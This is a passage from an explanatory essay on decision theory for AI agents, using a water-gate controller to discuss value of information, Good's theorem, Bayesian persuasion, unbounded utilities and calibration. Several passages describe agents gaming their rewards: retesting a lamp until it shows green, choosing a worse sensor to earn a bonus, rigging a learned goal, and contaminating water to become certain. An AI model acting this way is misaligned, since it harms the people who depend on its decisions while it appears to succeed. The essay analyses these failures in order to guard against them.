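An agent can also exploit a fixed table without tampering with the sensor. Suppose the lamp shows red, and the controller runs the test again and gets green. If the lamp's errors are independent, the odds of clean water are 4 × (1/18) × 9.5, or about 2.1 to 1. The probability of clean water is then 0.68, and releasing it scores −25.4. A table based only on the latest colour would still give release a score of 7.18, so a controller using it would repeat the test until the lamp turned green.

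*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proposes a restriction that blocks this kind of gain. Its agent has one set of beliefs about the reward it will receive and another about the reward that the true utility function would give. It may take an action only if the two agree about the probability of each reward. For example, a chess program could not tamper with its reward signal if it were almost certain that tampering would produce the signal for a win but doubted that the resulting position was a win. The restriction would also stop an agent that took a green lamp as its reward for clean water from using the film at the gate, because the film raises the probability of a green lamp to 1 but leaves the probability of clean water at 0.8.

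### Why the score has to be linear in probability

The score for releasing the water is 110p − 100, where p is the probability that the water is clean. Each extra percentage point of probability therefore adds 1.1 points.

A designer might prefer a rule closer to a safety standard, such as 1 point whenever the controller's probability that the water is clean reaches 0.9. Suppose the controller can choose its own lamp. The table below compares the original lamp with two others on water that is clean 80% of the time.

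| Lamp | Green when clean | Green when contaminated | P(clean) after green | How often the controller gets the point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 10% | 0.974 | 78% |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 1.000 | 80% |
| Chosen to earn the point | 100% | 44% | 0.900 | 89% |

The controller prefers the third lamp, the worst detector of contaminated water, even to a perfect one. Its probability of 0.9 is accurate because it accounts for the lamp's errors, so the preference doesn't come from self-deception. The third lamp turns green for just enough contaminated water to lower the probability that water is clean after a green light to the standard. The water is no cleaner, and 0.9 is still too low to justify a release, which would score −1.

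The figure of 89% follows from the rule that an agent's prior must equal the average of its possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each one is. With the third lamp, the posterior is 0.9 in 89% of cases and 0 in the remaining 11%, which averages to the prior of 0.8. The controller can't produce a posterior of 0.9 more than 0.8/0.9 (about 89%) of the time, because the average would then exceed the prior. But the rule fixes only the average, so the controller can choose how the posteriors are spread around it.

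*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies the same calculation with two people. A prosecutor wants a conviction, and a judge will convict if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the result honestly. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to a conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor does better with one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. An incriminating result then makes the probability of guilt exactly 0.5, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

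Their general result uses a plot of the prosecutor's payoff against the judge's probability of guilt. The best payoff that any investigation can achieve is the height, at the prior, of the lowest concave curve that never goes below this plot. (A concave curve bends downwards, like an arch.) The prosecutor gains from persuasion only if the curve is higher than the payoff at the prior. If the payoff is a straight line, the curve coincides with it, so the prosecutor gains nothing.

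Kamenica and Gentzkow note that their model of persuasion is closely connected to economic models of people who care about their own beliefs and choose what information to obtain. A controller that gets a bonus when the probability it assigns to an outcome reaches 0.9 is such an agent. It chooses what evidence to gather, like the prosecutor in their example, and updates its beliefs on that evidence, like the judge.

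Concave payoffs, which curve the opposite way from a simple reward for certainty, cause a different problem. Suppose the controller's score is the square root of p. It scores √0.8, or about 0.894, without the lamp, but averages only 0.864 with the original lamp and 0.8 with a perfect one. The controller would therefore do best by never looking at the lamp, even if looking carried no penalty.

Kosoy derives linearity differently, by defining the state of the environment in terms of what the agent's experiments could reveal. Suppose the controller knows that someone filled the pipe by drawing lots, with an 80% chance of clean water. In another case there was no lottery, but the controller is 80% confident that the water is clean. If every possible experiment has the same chances of each result in both cases, the controller can't distinguish them. Under expected utility theory, the lottery is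 worth the weighted average of its outcomes. The other case must have the same value, because otherwise the utility would depend on a difference that no experiment could detect.

Some designers use rewards that are not linear in probability. *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (2025) presents a planner for rewards that depend directly on the agent's beliefs, often through entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Such rewards suit agents whose job is to gather information, but they are not enough by themselves for the gate. *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions For Scaling Up Active Perception* (2020) points out that an agent whose only goal is to reduce uncertainty has no preference between states, as long as it knows which one it is in. A gate controller with only that goal would receive the same reward for being certain the water is contaminated as for being certain it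 is clean.

The 2020 paper also shows how some of these rewards fit the ordinary framework. Suppose the agent has an extra action, guessing the hidden state, which earns 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise. The expected utility is p for guessing "clean" and 1 − p for guessing "contaminated". Each is a straight line in p, and an agent that chooses the better guess gets the larger of the two, which traces a V as p goes from 0 to 1. The paper proves that any reward for beliefs that is the maximum of a set of straight lines is equivalent to a set of prediction actions with ordinary payoffs.

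The linearity requirement therefore applies to each action separately. At the gate, the score for the better action is the larger of 0 and 110p − 100, where p is the probability that the water is clean. This score is flat until p reaches about 0.91 and then rises. The bend is harmless because it comes from a real choice between actions, and a better-informed controller can use that choice to send the town more clean water or less contaminated water. A bonus for reaching 0.9 would reward the controller for its belief even if the town's water didn't improve.

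Keeping the average belief fixed isn't enough to prevent manipulation when the agent also has to learn its goal. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) call a learning process unriggable if the agent's actions can't change the expected reward function it will learn. In their example, a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its goal is to make that side win. Before the toss, the program can swap the goals, so that whichever side it plays, its goal is for the other side to win. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the program will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

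Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition, "uninfluenceable", under which the correct reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can learn but can't control. In the chess example, the swap changes which goal goes with which result of the toss, so the process fails this condition.

### Using only the most probable state or model

Using only the most probable hidden state can take less computation than averaging over every state, but it ignores the sensor's reliability except when that changes which state is most probable. At the gate, release would be worth +10 after green and −100 after red. The gap between the readings would be 110 points, as it would be with a perfect lamp, instead of 87.2.

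This shortcut happens to give the right decisions with the original lamp, but not with one that shows green for half of all contaminated water. Release after green then scores −2.8, but an agent that considers only the most probable state still counts it as +10 and opens the gate. It also has no reason to check further. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a lost agent may do well to ask for directions or read a map, which requires it to track its uncertainty.

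Hibbard's agent uses a less drastic shortcut by choosing the single most probable model of its environment. It scores each candidate by multiplying the model's prior probability by the probability the model gives to the agent's history. It then averages over the hidden states within the chosen model. Hibbard prefers one model with built-in randomness to a distribution over many deterministic programs because a single model is simpler and more practical. Still, no known algorithm always finds the best model, so he suggests searching only a finite set and settling for a good model.

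The loss is easiest to see when two models are almost equally probable. Suppose the controller is 60% confident that the lamp works as specified and 40% confident that it is stuck on green. It then sees green:

- If it works, a green lamp has a probability of 0.78. If it is stuck, the probability is 1.
- The probability that the lamp works therefore falls to 0.468 / 0.868, or about 0.54.
- The working lamp is still the more probable model. An agent that uses only this model puts clean water at 0.974 and scores release at 7.18.
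- An agent that uses both models puts clean water at (0.456 + 0.320) / 0.868, or 0.894, and scores release at −1.7.

The first agent opens the gate and the second keeps it shut. Dropping a model is safe only if its probability, multiplied by the difference it would make, is too small to change the decision. A model with a probability of 1 in 1,000 may be safe to drop when the worst outcome has a utility of −100, but not when it has a utility of −100,000.

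### Very large stakes at very small probabilities

An agent that keeps every model faces the opposite danger. Suppose it considers a series of possible disasters, each half as probable as the one before but three times as bad. If the first has a probability of 1/2 and a harm of 3, it contributes 1.5 to the expected harm. The second contributes 2.25 and the tenth about 58. The contributions grow without limit, so the expected harm is infinite and the least probable disasters dominate it.

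De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that something similar happens to any agent in a very general class. Such an agent gives a positive probability to every computable environment that fits its data. These probabilities may shrink quickly from one environment to the next, but each has a positive lower limit that a program could compute. If the agent's utility function is computable, its expected utilities converge only if the function is bounded, meaning that every outcome scores between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum.

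De Blanc's proof uses a function B that grows too fast to be computable. If all programs are listed in order, B(n) is the largest number that any of the first n programs produces from a given input. Short programs can produce enormous numbers, and B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. The reciprocal of the lower bound on the probabilities is computable, so B exceeds that too. De Blanc uses the programs that produce these numbers to construct infinitely many environments whose utilities, positive or negative, are at least as large in absolute value as one divided by their probability. Each environment therefore adds a term of absolute value at least 1 to the expected utility, so the sum can't converge.

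More data doesn't help, because the constructed environments agree with everything the agent has seen and differ only in what comes next. A controller with this kind of prior could watch the river for a century and still have no finite expected utility for opening the gate.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to agents that act repeatedly and whose utility depends on their whole sequence of perceptions. If a computable utility function has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If it has no lower limit either, the expected utility is undefined, so the agent can't use it to compare policies. De Blanc lists four ways to avoid this problem: a utility function that does not depend on perceptions alone, an uncomputable utility function, a smaller set of possible environments, or a bounded utility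 function.

The second theorem does not apply to agents with world-based utility, but convergence is still not guaranteed. De Blanc notes that the outcome would depend on the particular utility function and that his argument may extend to other utility functions. Averaging out hidden variables has the same problem, because it requires those averages to exist. Restricting the set of environments can make the sums finite, but it requires deciding in advance that some computable environments are impossible.

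Even when every sum is finite, a tiny probability can control a decision. In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands money and threatens an enormous harm if the victim refuses. The victim is almost certain the threat is empty, but the stranger can always name a harm large enough to outweigh the doubt. Suppose the gate's lamp is red, and the controller receives a message that holding the water will cause a disaster with a utility of −1 trillion. If the controller gives this a probability of 1 in a billion, holding the water has an expected utility of −1,000, compared with −80 for releasing it. The controller therefore opens the gate and probably poisons the town.

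Opening the gate might also cause such a disaster, but the two possibilities cancel only if their probabilities are almost exactly equal. With 1 trillion points at stake, a difference of 1 in 10 billion between the probabilities is worth 100 points, more than enough to override the red lamp.

The economist Robert Aumann used a similar case to argue that utilities should be bounded. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises his argument that if utilities were unbounded, then for any chance of winning, however small, some prize would be so good that a person should give up a long and happy life for that chance. Hibbard's agent avoids this problem because his framework limits utility to values between 0 and 1 and discounts the future so that the total stays finite.

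*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) finds a similar role for bounds when programs design their successors. Even if the programs' fitness converges to its highest possible level, a small chance of one catastrophic program could make expected utility fall without limit. But expected utility does converge if the average utility at each level of fitness is bounded and changes continuously with fitness.

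Bounding utility guarantees that expected utility converges, but it doesn't guarantee sensible decisions. If the gate's lowest possible utility were −1 trillion, the threatening message would still work. For a red lamp's −80 to outweigh a 1-in-a-billion threat, that minimum would have to be above −80 billion. The designer therefore needs to choose the bound with the smallest credible probabilities in mind.

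A tight limit also causes problems. Suppose each poisoned town counts as −100, with a floor of −1,000. Ten poisoned towns then score the same as a thousand, so an agent that expected to lose ten would do nothing to protect the other 990. It would also take terrible gambles, such as choosing a 99% chance of losing a thousand towns and a 1% chance of losing none over losing ten for certain, because the gamble has an expected score of −990 and the certain loss scores −1,000. A smooth curve would make the change less abrupt, but any bounded function must eventually flatten out if the harm can keep growing.

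Ignoring all probabilities below some cutoff has a similar weakness. With a cutoff of 1 in a million, an agent would ignore a thousand separate dangers of 1 in 2 million each, although together they amount to about 1 in 2,000. Its decision would depend on whether it modeled the dangers separately or as one.

*Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* instead allows infinite utilities. If a long and happy life has infinite utility, and nothing is better, then a tiny chance of a finite prize can't justify giving it up. At the gate, though, an infinite penalty for poisoning the town would outweigh any finite benefit of clean water. The agent would have to be completely certain the water was safe before opening the gate, and it couldn't get that certainty from a lamp with any chance of a false green.

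## When is it worth gathering more evidence?

So far we have assumed that the controller at the water gate can use its lamp at no cost. In practice, sensors, repeat tests and laboratory reports take money and time, and an agent has to decide whether to use them before it knows what they will show. It can make that decision with the figures it already has.

### The value of information

Ronald Howard, a pioneer of decision analysis, defined the value of information in 1966. It is the highest expected utility an agent can achieve if it sees a piece of evidence before choosing, minus the highest it can achieve if it doesn't. At the gate:

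- Without the lamp, the best choice is to hold the water, which is worth 0.
- With the lamp, the controller releases on green and holds on red, which is worth 0.76 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 5.6.
- With perfect knowledge, it releases whenever the water is clean, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8.

The lamp is therefore worth 5.6 points, and no sensor could be worth more than 8 for this decision. The controller should check the lamp if that means giving up less than 5.6 points. If the price is in money, 5.6 may be slightly off, because paying can leave the buyer less able to bear a loss. *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (2013) notes that the difference only approximates the value of information for this purpose.

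The value of a test depends on what the agent already knows. Suppose a laboratory test can determine with certainty whether the water is clean, but reduces utility by 2 points. Before the lamp lights, the result would be worth 8 points. After a green lamp it is worth 2.56, because it raises the expected utility from 7.18 to 9.74. After a red lamp it is worth 1.82, because there is still an 18% chance that the controller is holding back clean water. The controller should therefore send a sample to the laboratory after green but not after red.

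A reading that can't change the choice is worth nothing, however much it reduces uncertainty. Suppose a flood lowers the prior probability of clean water to 0.5. A green lamp then raises it to 0.905, just short of the 0.91 needed for release, and a red lamp lowers it to 0.05. The controller holds the water either way, so the lamp is worth 0. Yet it removes 0.62 bits of uncertainty on average (one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss), compared with 0.44 bits when the prior was 0.8 and the lamp was worth 5.6. Ezawa (2013), in *Value of Evidence on Influence Diagrams*, objects to using entropy to decide what to observe because entropy depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, not on what they are worth.

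The original lamp has value only for priors between about 0.51 and 0.994. Its value peaks at 7.7 when the prior is 0.91, where releasing and holding would have equal expected utility without the lamp.

All this assumes that the reading is the last one before the choice. At a prior of 0.5, reading one lamp is worth nothing, but reading two lamps with independent errors is worth 4.0, because two green readings are enough to justify release, so an agent that values each reading separately would refuse both.

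A particular result can also be bad news. In Ezawa's example, an agent chooses between sending a spacecraft to Mars or to Venus, with a 60% chance of success for either. Success is worth 50 on Mars and 100 on Venus, and failure is worth 10 on Mars and −10 on Venus. Venus is the better choice, with an expected value of 56. If the agent learns in advance that the mission will fail, it chooses Mars and gets 10, which is 46 less than it expected. If it learns that the mission will succeed, it chooses Venus and gets 100, which is 44 more. On average, learning the outcome in advance gains the agent 8. The mission was going to fail anyway, so the bad news doesn't cause the loss. It raises the agent's payoff by 20, from −10 on Venus to 10 on Mars, and it comes 40% of the time, which accounts for the average gain of 8.

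### Good's theorem

In a 1967 note, the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers an agent's expected utility, and raises it unless some single action is best after every possible reading. Evidence is free in this sense only if gathering it uses no resources, causes no delay and forgoes no opportunities. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, points out that Janina Hosiasson had already proved the result in 1931. According to Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, later writers neglected her paper. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s but never published it.

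The gate example shows how the proof works. The table splits each action's expected utility into the part from cases where the lamp is green and the part from cases where it is red.

| | Green | Red | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 5.6 | −17.6 | −12 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better action in each column | 5.6 | 0 | 5.6 |

An agent that can't see the lamp has to pick one row and accept its total, but an agent that can see it can pick the larger entry in each column. Seeing the lamp can't lower the agent's total, because each entry it picks is at least as large as the entry in the same column of any fixed row.

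In general, let g(o, a) be the part of action a's expected utility that comes from cases with reading o:

g(o, a) = Σ P(s) × P(o given s) × u(s, a)

where the sum runs over the hidden states s. Then

Σ max g(o, a) ≥ max Σ g(o, a)

where the sums run over readings and each maximum is over actions. The left side is the expected utility of looking first, and the right side is that of choosing now. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare this to a government that may set a different tax regime in each state. By its own measure of total income it can't do worse than with one national regime, since it could still choose the same regime everywhere.

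The theorem is about expectations. In 2% of cases the lamp is green and the water is contaminated, and the controller would have done better not to look. The proof also relies on several conditions, some of which Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out explicitly:

- Looking changes neither the hidden state nor what the actions achieve.
- The agent is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action.
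- The possible readings exclude one another, and the agent learns exactly which one occurred.
- The agent maximises expected utility.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) adds the technical condition that the prior's probabilities sum to 1 and add up correctly even over infinitely many possibilities.

### Where free evidence can hurt

Skyrms illustrates a failure of the first condition with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, adds the case of a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography but can find out who the villain is before choosing, which would spoil the novel. A commenter replies that reading a spoiled novel is a different act from reading an unspoiled one. This is a better description of the case, but the reader still has good reason not to find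 out.

Looking can also matter because someone else anticipates it. In another of Schwarz's cases, a reliable predictor puts $1 in a black box if she expects you to look out of the window, and $2 in a white box if she doesn't. You think the two predictions are equally likely. If you don't look, you take the white box, which has an expected payoff of $1. If you look, you become confident that she predicted it and take the black box, which has an expected payoff of only 50 cents at your original odds. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* makes the general point that extra information can lower expected utility in games.

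The theorem also fails for evidential decision theory, which judges an act by how good the world probably is given that the agent performs it. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if she expected you to leave a visible $1,000 behind. Skyrms supposes that she offers to let you look inside the closed box before you choose. An evidential decision theorist would refuse, because they would take both boxes whatever they saw, and taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty.

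#### Agents that may not update correctly

Good's proof assumes that the agent will update by Bayes' rule and is certain of this in advance. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that this certainty is unreasonable, because how someone's beliefs will change is an empirical matter. A person might have a stroke, for example, and fail to update correctly. If an agent has such doubts, maximising expected utility can require it to refuse free and relevant evidence, even if it would in fact have updated perfectly.

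At the gate, suppose there is a probability q that the controller will draw the opposite conclusion from the lamp, releasing on red and holding on green. This would be worth −17.6, so the lamp's value becomes

5.6 × (1 − q) − 17.6 × q

which is negative if q is above about 0.24. A controller with a larger chance of such an error should keep the lamp covered if it can't correct the error later. A lamp with crossed wires is less of a problem, because a controller that suspects the wiring can include the doubt in its sensor model. Only doubts about its own future reasoning make it refuse to look.

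#### Risk-averse rules

Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, argues that it can be irrational to look for more evidence before a decision when the possible gains don't offset the risk of being misled. Buchak's rule, risk-weighted expected utility, starts from the worst outcome and adds each improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well and the function r expresses the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might use r(p) = p³, which gives less weight to uncertain improvements.

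At the gate, the plan to look and release only on green leads to −100 with probability 0.02, 0 with probability 0.22 and +10 with probability 0.76. Its risk-weighted score is

−100 + 0.98³ × 100 + 0.76³ × 10 ≈ −1.5

Holding without looking scores 0, so the agent prefers not to look. But if it did see green, release would score

−100 + 0.9744³ × 110 ≈ 1.8

and it would open the gate. The agent therefore turns down a free lamp because it foresees that it would act on a green light, which its present attitude to risk counts as a mistake. If it could commit itself to holding the water whatever the lamp showed, looking would do no harm.

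Some decision theorists treat this as a reason to reject the rule, and Neth reports that Buchak considers it a serious drawback. Ahmed and Salow don't take a side, but they offer a possible reply, which is that the objection depends on the assumption that free evidence is always worth having, and that is part of what is in dispute. A little evidence can move someone's beliefs towards the truth or away from it. In the classical theory the expected benefits always outweigh this risk, but in a theory that permits more caution they may not. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) go further, arguing that if Buchak's kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even for someone who cares only about having accurate beliefs. The dispute therefore depends on whether such caution is rational. A town that wants a risk-averse controller can put its aversion into the utilities, for example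 by lowering the −100, and keep the guarantee that free evidence won't hurt.

#### Readings that the agent can't identify exactly

In Ahmed and Salow's other counterexample, the agent still maximizes expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule. A clock has one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings. At a glance, you can place the hand only to within one position, so if it points at 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. You can buy a bet that pays $1 if the position is odd and another that pays $1 if it is even, each for 60 cents. Before looking, you give each a probability of one half, so you buy neither. But if you look and the hand is at 53, two of the three positions you consider possible are even, so you buy the bet on even and lose. Likewise, if the hand is at an even position, you buy the bet on odd and lose. You can foresee that looking will lose you 60 cents, so you should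 not look.

Ahmed and Salow argue that if you learn "52, 53 or 54", you can't work out that the hand is at 53, even though only that position produces this evidence, because you don't know exactly what your evidence is. If the hand were at 52, which you can't rule out, you would have learned "51, 52 or 53" instead. They also show that the problem remains when you are most confident in the middle position, at a suitable price for the bets, as long as you give each neighbouring position a probability above one quarter.

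Their argument depends on a contested view of perception. It is weak when applied to the gate's controller, which receives either "green" or "red" and can store which one. It would apply more naturally to an inspector who judges the water's cloudiness by eye.

Ahmed and Salow propose a weaker principle that holds in both of their counterexamples: an agent should make its action depend on the true answer to a question if doing so takes no time or resources. The agent can follow this principle without anyone learning the answer, for example by wiring a valve to open only when the lamp is green. Having this option can't hurt by the agent's own standard, because the agent can still choose to do the same thing whatever the answer.

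### Comparing sensors

Good's theorem compares a sensor with no sensor. David Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) extends the comparison to any two sensors. One sensor is at least as informative as another if its readings can be turned into the other's by adding random noise that carries no further information about the hidden state. Blackwell showed that this condition holds exactly when every agent that maximises expected utility, whatever its prior and utility function, finds the first sensor at least as valuable as the second.

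Suppose the lamp's signal reaches the controller through a radio link that swaps green and red 5% of the time. The controller then sees green for 90.5% of clean water and 14% of contaminated water, and the signal's value falls from 5.6 to 4.44. The signal received over the link can't be worth more than the lamp's original signal, whatever the prior or the stakes. Good's theorem is the special case in which the noise removes all the information from the signal.

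A fact from *Informational Substitutes* (2017) helps explain the result. In any decision problem, the expected utility of the best action is a convex function of the agent's probabilities, which means it never curves downwards. At the gate, this function is the larger of 0 and 110p − 100. Noise pulls the posteriors towards the prior, and because the function is convex, this can't raise its average value.

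For many pairs of sensors, neither is better for every purpose, so an engineer can't always choose between them without knowing what the town has at stake. The lamp that a controller would choose to earn a bonus for reaching 0.9 is green for all clean water and 44% of contaminated water. It is worth nothing at the gate, because even its green light doesn't justify release. But if contaminated water were only a nuisance, with a utility of −2, this lamp would be worth 0.22, because its red light proves that the water is contaminated. The original lamp would then be worthless, because the controller would release the water even on red.

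### Finding incentives to observe from a diagram

Before the probabilities or utilities are settled, a designer may want to know what an agent would try to find out. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses a diagram to work this out. The diagram has nodes for chance events, the agent's decision and utility, with arrows from causes to effects. An arrow from a node to the decision means that the agent sees that node before choosing. The agent has an incentive to observe a node if adding such an arrow would raise the highest expected utility it can achieve.

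In one example, a program recommends how many calories a user should eat to become fit. The best intake depends on the user's physical activity, which the program can't measure. It receives a step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of walking distance that the tracker calculates from the steps alone. The program has an incentive to observe physical activity, and since it can't, the step count is useful, but the distance estimate isn't because it adds no information beyond the step count.

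The general test asks whether information can flow from a node to a utility that the decision affects, given what the agent already sees. It follows paths through the diagram, ignoring the direction of the arrows except in these rules:

- In a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C), information flows from A to C unless the agent observes B.
- Where two arrows meet (A → B ← C), information flows only if the agent observes B or something that B affects.

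The second rule explains why an agent may want to inspect its own sensors. The condition of the bulb at the gate doesn't affect the water, and on its own it isn't evidence of whether the water is clean. But the bulb and the water both affect the lamp's colour, so once the controller has seen a red light, learning that the bulb is faulty makes clean water more probable.

The test applies only to nodes that the decision doesn't affect. A node passes if observing it could have value for some choice of numbers, so passing doesn't guarantee that the observation has value. The lamp passes at every prior, including 0.5, where it is worth nothing. If a node fails, observing it is worthless whatever the numbers. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gave the first correct proof that the test is complete, meaning that no other test based on the diagram alone could rule out more.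 A 1999 attempt had shown only that utility may depend on the node, but the best action could still be the same whatever the node's value. The 2021 proof therefore constructs a case in which observing the node increases expected utility.

The 2021 paper also shows that taking away one observation can make another valuable. In its example, a university's program predicts applicants' grades from their high school. Race affects which school a student attends, and affects grades only through the school. When the program has the school as an input, adding the applicant's race doesn't improve its predictions. If the designers hide the school, race becomes informative, and the program would use it if it were available.

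These results cover a single decision and assume that the designer has drawn the diagram correctly. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends the test to several decisions. The designer removes an arrow that carries no useful information, checks whether this makes another arrow useless, and repeats until no useless arrows remain. Any observation of a chance event whose arrow remains can have positive value. The proof requires that the agent can choose the best rule for each decision without knowing which rules it followed earlier. This condition always holds if the agent remembers all its past observations and decisions. The proof doesn't cover the value of remembering a past decision. For instance, an agent that always makes the same choice doesn't need to remember it.

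For agents that forget more than this, there is still no complete test. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) proved that some of the conditions in a proposed test are necessary, but did not prove this for the rest.

### Evidence as a goal in itself

The gate's controller values evidence only for helping it choose better. Some designers instead build agents that value evidence for its own sake, often because useful rewards are too rare to guide learning. One example is Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent, which gains utility by ruling out possible environments.

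How a knowledge-seeking agent behaves depends on how its utility function defines evidence. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) describes two agents that seek observations they consider improbable. One of them, the Shannon agent, gets a utility of −log P for a sequence of observations to which it gave probability P. This leads the agent to learn in a deterministic environment, where surprise comes only from ignorance, but in a noisy environment surprise can also come from chance. A fair coin yields one bit of surprise on every toss, so the agent could watch one forever without learning anything. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes this kind of agent from one that maximises expected information gain, which is how much it expects its beliefs about the environment to change. The latter gains nothing from a coin it already knows to be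 fair. Leike notes that knowledge-seeking agents never have to balance exploration against the pursuit of reward, because they only explore.

Other designs combine the two motives. Bachman, Sordoni and Trischler (2016), in *Towards Information-Seeking Agents*, trained neural networks on tasks that require gathering clues, using rewards for the task together with rewards that encourage the search for information. In a quantity called expected free energy, which an agent tries to minimise, the combination is part of the definition:

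G = −(expected log preference for what the agent will observe) − (expected information gain)

*Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) proves that minimising G is the same as maximising information gain if the agent prefers all observations equally and costs are accounted for separately. If its preferences are unequal, the two objectives can lead to different actions.

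A bonus for information changes how many points the controller will sacrifice to get it. After the flood, when the prior is 0.5, seeing the lamp has no instrumental value. With a bonus of 1 point per bit, the controller would still sacrifice up to 0.62 points to see it. With a bonus of 20 points per bit, it would sacrifice up to 12.4, more than the value of successfully delivering clean water, and it might keep testing while the town went without water.

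The designs differ most once the task needs no further observation, as when a contaminated well is permanently sealed. An agent that values evidence only as a means then stops paying for observations and has no preference about free ones. (While it is still learning how its sensors relate to the world, a reading may be useful later even if it can't change the present choice.)

A knowledge-seeking agent keeps gathering evidence as long as it has environments left to rule out. It might unseal a town's contaminated well to see how fast the contamination spreads. If it eventually learned everything it could, it would value every action equally, including poisoning the town.

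An agent rewarded at each step for low uncertainty about the water can stop looking once it is certain. If it can tip a contaminant into the pipe, it can also become certain without reading the lamp, because doing so lowers the probability that the water is clean from 0.8 to 0.

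## What happens when the agent is wrong about its sensors?

The lamp at the water gate is worth 5.6 points per decision only if the controller knows how often the lamp errs. The controller believes that the lamp shows green for 10% of contaminated water. An engineer may have measured that figure on a new bulb that has since aged. If the true figure is now 50%, a controller with the old sensor model will keep opening the gate on green even though it should hold the water back.

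### Calibration and discrimination

A controller's probabilities can be good in two ways. They are calibrated if they match frequencies, so that about 90% of the water it considers 90% likely to be clean is clean. They discriminate if they differ between clean and contaminated water. If 80% of loads are clean, a controller that ignores its lamp and always gives 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but it can't tell one load from another. One that gives 0.6 to all clean water and 0.4 to all contaminated water separates them perfectly, but it is badly calibrated and would never open the gate.

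The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, measures both. It is the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the water is clean and 0 if it is contaminated. Lower scores are better. The score is "proper", meaning that a forecaster does best on average by stating the probability it actually holds. If the controller believes p but states q, its expected penalty is

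p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is lowest when q equals p.

A standard decomposition splits the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration

Uncertainty is the share of clean water multiplied by the share of contaminated water, here 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so it depends only on the water. Resolution is the average squared difference between the true frequency of clean water after each reading and the overall frequency of 0.8. Miscalibration is the average squared difference between the stated probability after each reading and the true frequency after that reading. The table compares four controllers. "Failed" means the lamp now shows green for 50% of contaminated water.

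| Controller | Resolution | Miscalibration | Brier score | Points per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the lamp, always gives 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0 |
| Sound lamp, correct sensor model | 0.108 | 0 | 0.052 | 5.6 |
| Failed lamp, old sensor model | 0.043 | 0.009 | 0.126 | −2.4 |
| Failed lamp, updated sensor model | 0.043 | 0 | 0.117 | 0 |

The failed lamp worsens the Brier score mostly because it no longer discriminates, and miscalibration adds little. In the gate decisions, however, miscalibration causes all the loss. A controller with a failed lamp and an updated sensor model holds the water back and loses nothing, while one with the old sensor model opens the gate and loses 2.4 points per decision. The controller with the old model even gets a better Brier score than one with no lamp at all, although the town would be better off with no lamp. The Brier score penalises errors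 in probability wherever they occur, but only errors that cross the threshold of 0.91 change what the gate does. A designer should therefore check calibration near the threshold separately instead of relying on one overall score.

### The cost of a wrong error rate

Let f be the true share of contaminated water that turns the lamp green. A controller that releases on green and holds on red gets

0.76 × 10 − 0.2 × f × 100 = 7.6 − 20f

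per decision. At the assumed rate of 10%, this is the familiar 5.6. It falls to 1.6 at 30%, reaches zero at 38%, and is −2.4 at 50%.

When the true rate is at most 38%, the controller overestimates its results but makes the right choices. At 30%, for example, it expects 5.6 points and gets 1.6, but a controller that knew the true rate could do no better with this lamp. Beyond 38%, the town loses 0.2 points per decision for each additional percentage point. Conversely, if the lamp is sound but the controller believes that f is above 38%, it never opens the gate and gives up 5.6 points each time.

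The controller may also be unsure of f. Since 7.6 − 20f is linear in f, a decision based on one reading depends only on the average value of f. If the controller thinks the lamp either still works as specified or has declined to 50%, it should keep releasing on green until the probability of the decline exceeds 70%, when the average value of f reaches 38%. If the alternative is a lamp that turns green for all contaminated water, the limit is about 31%.

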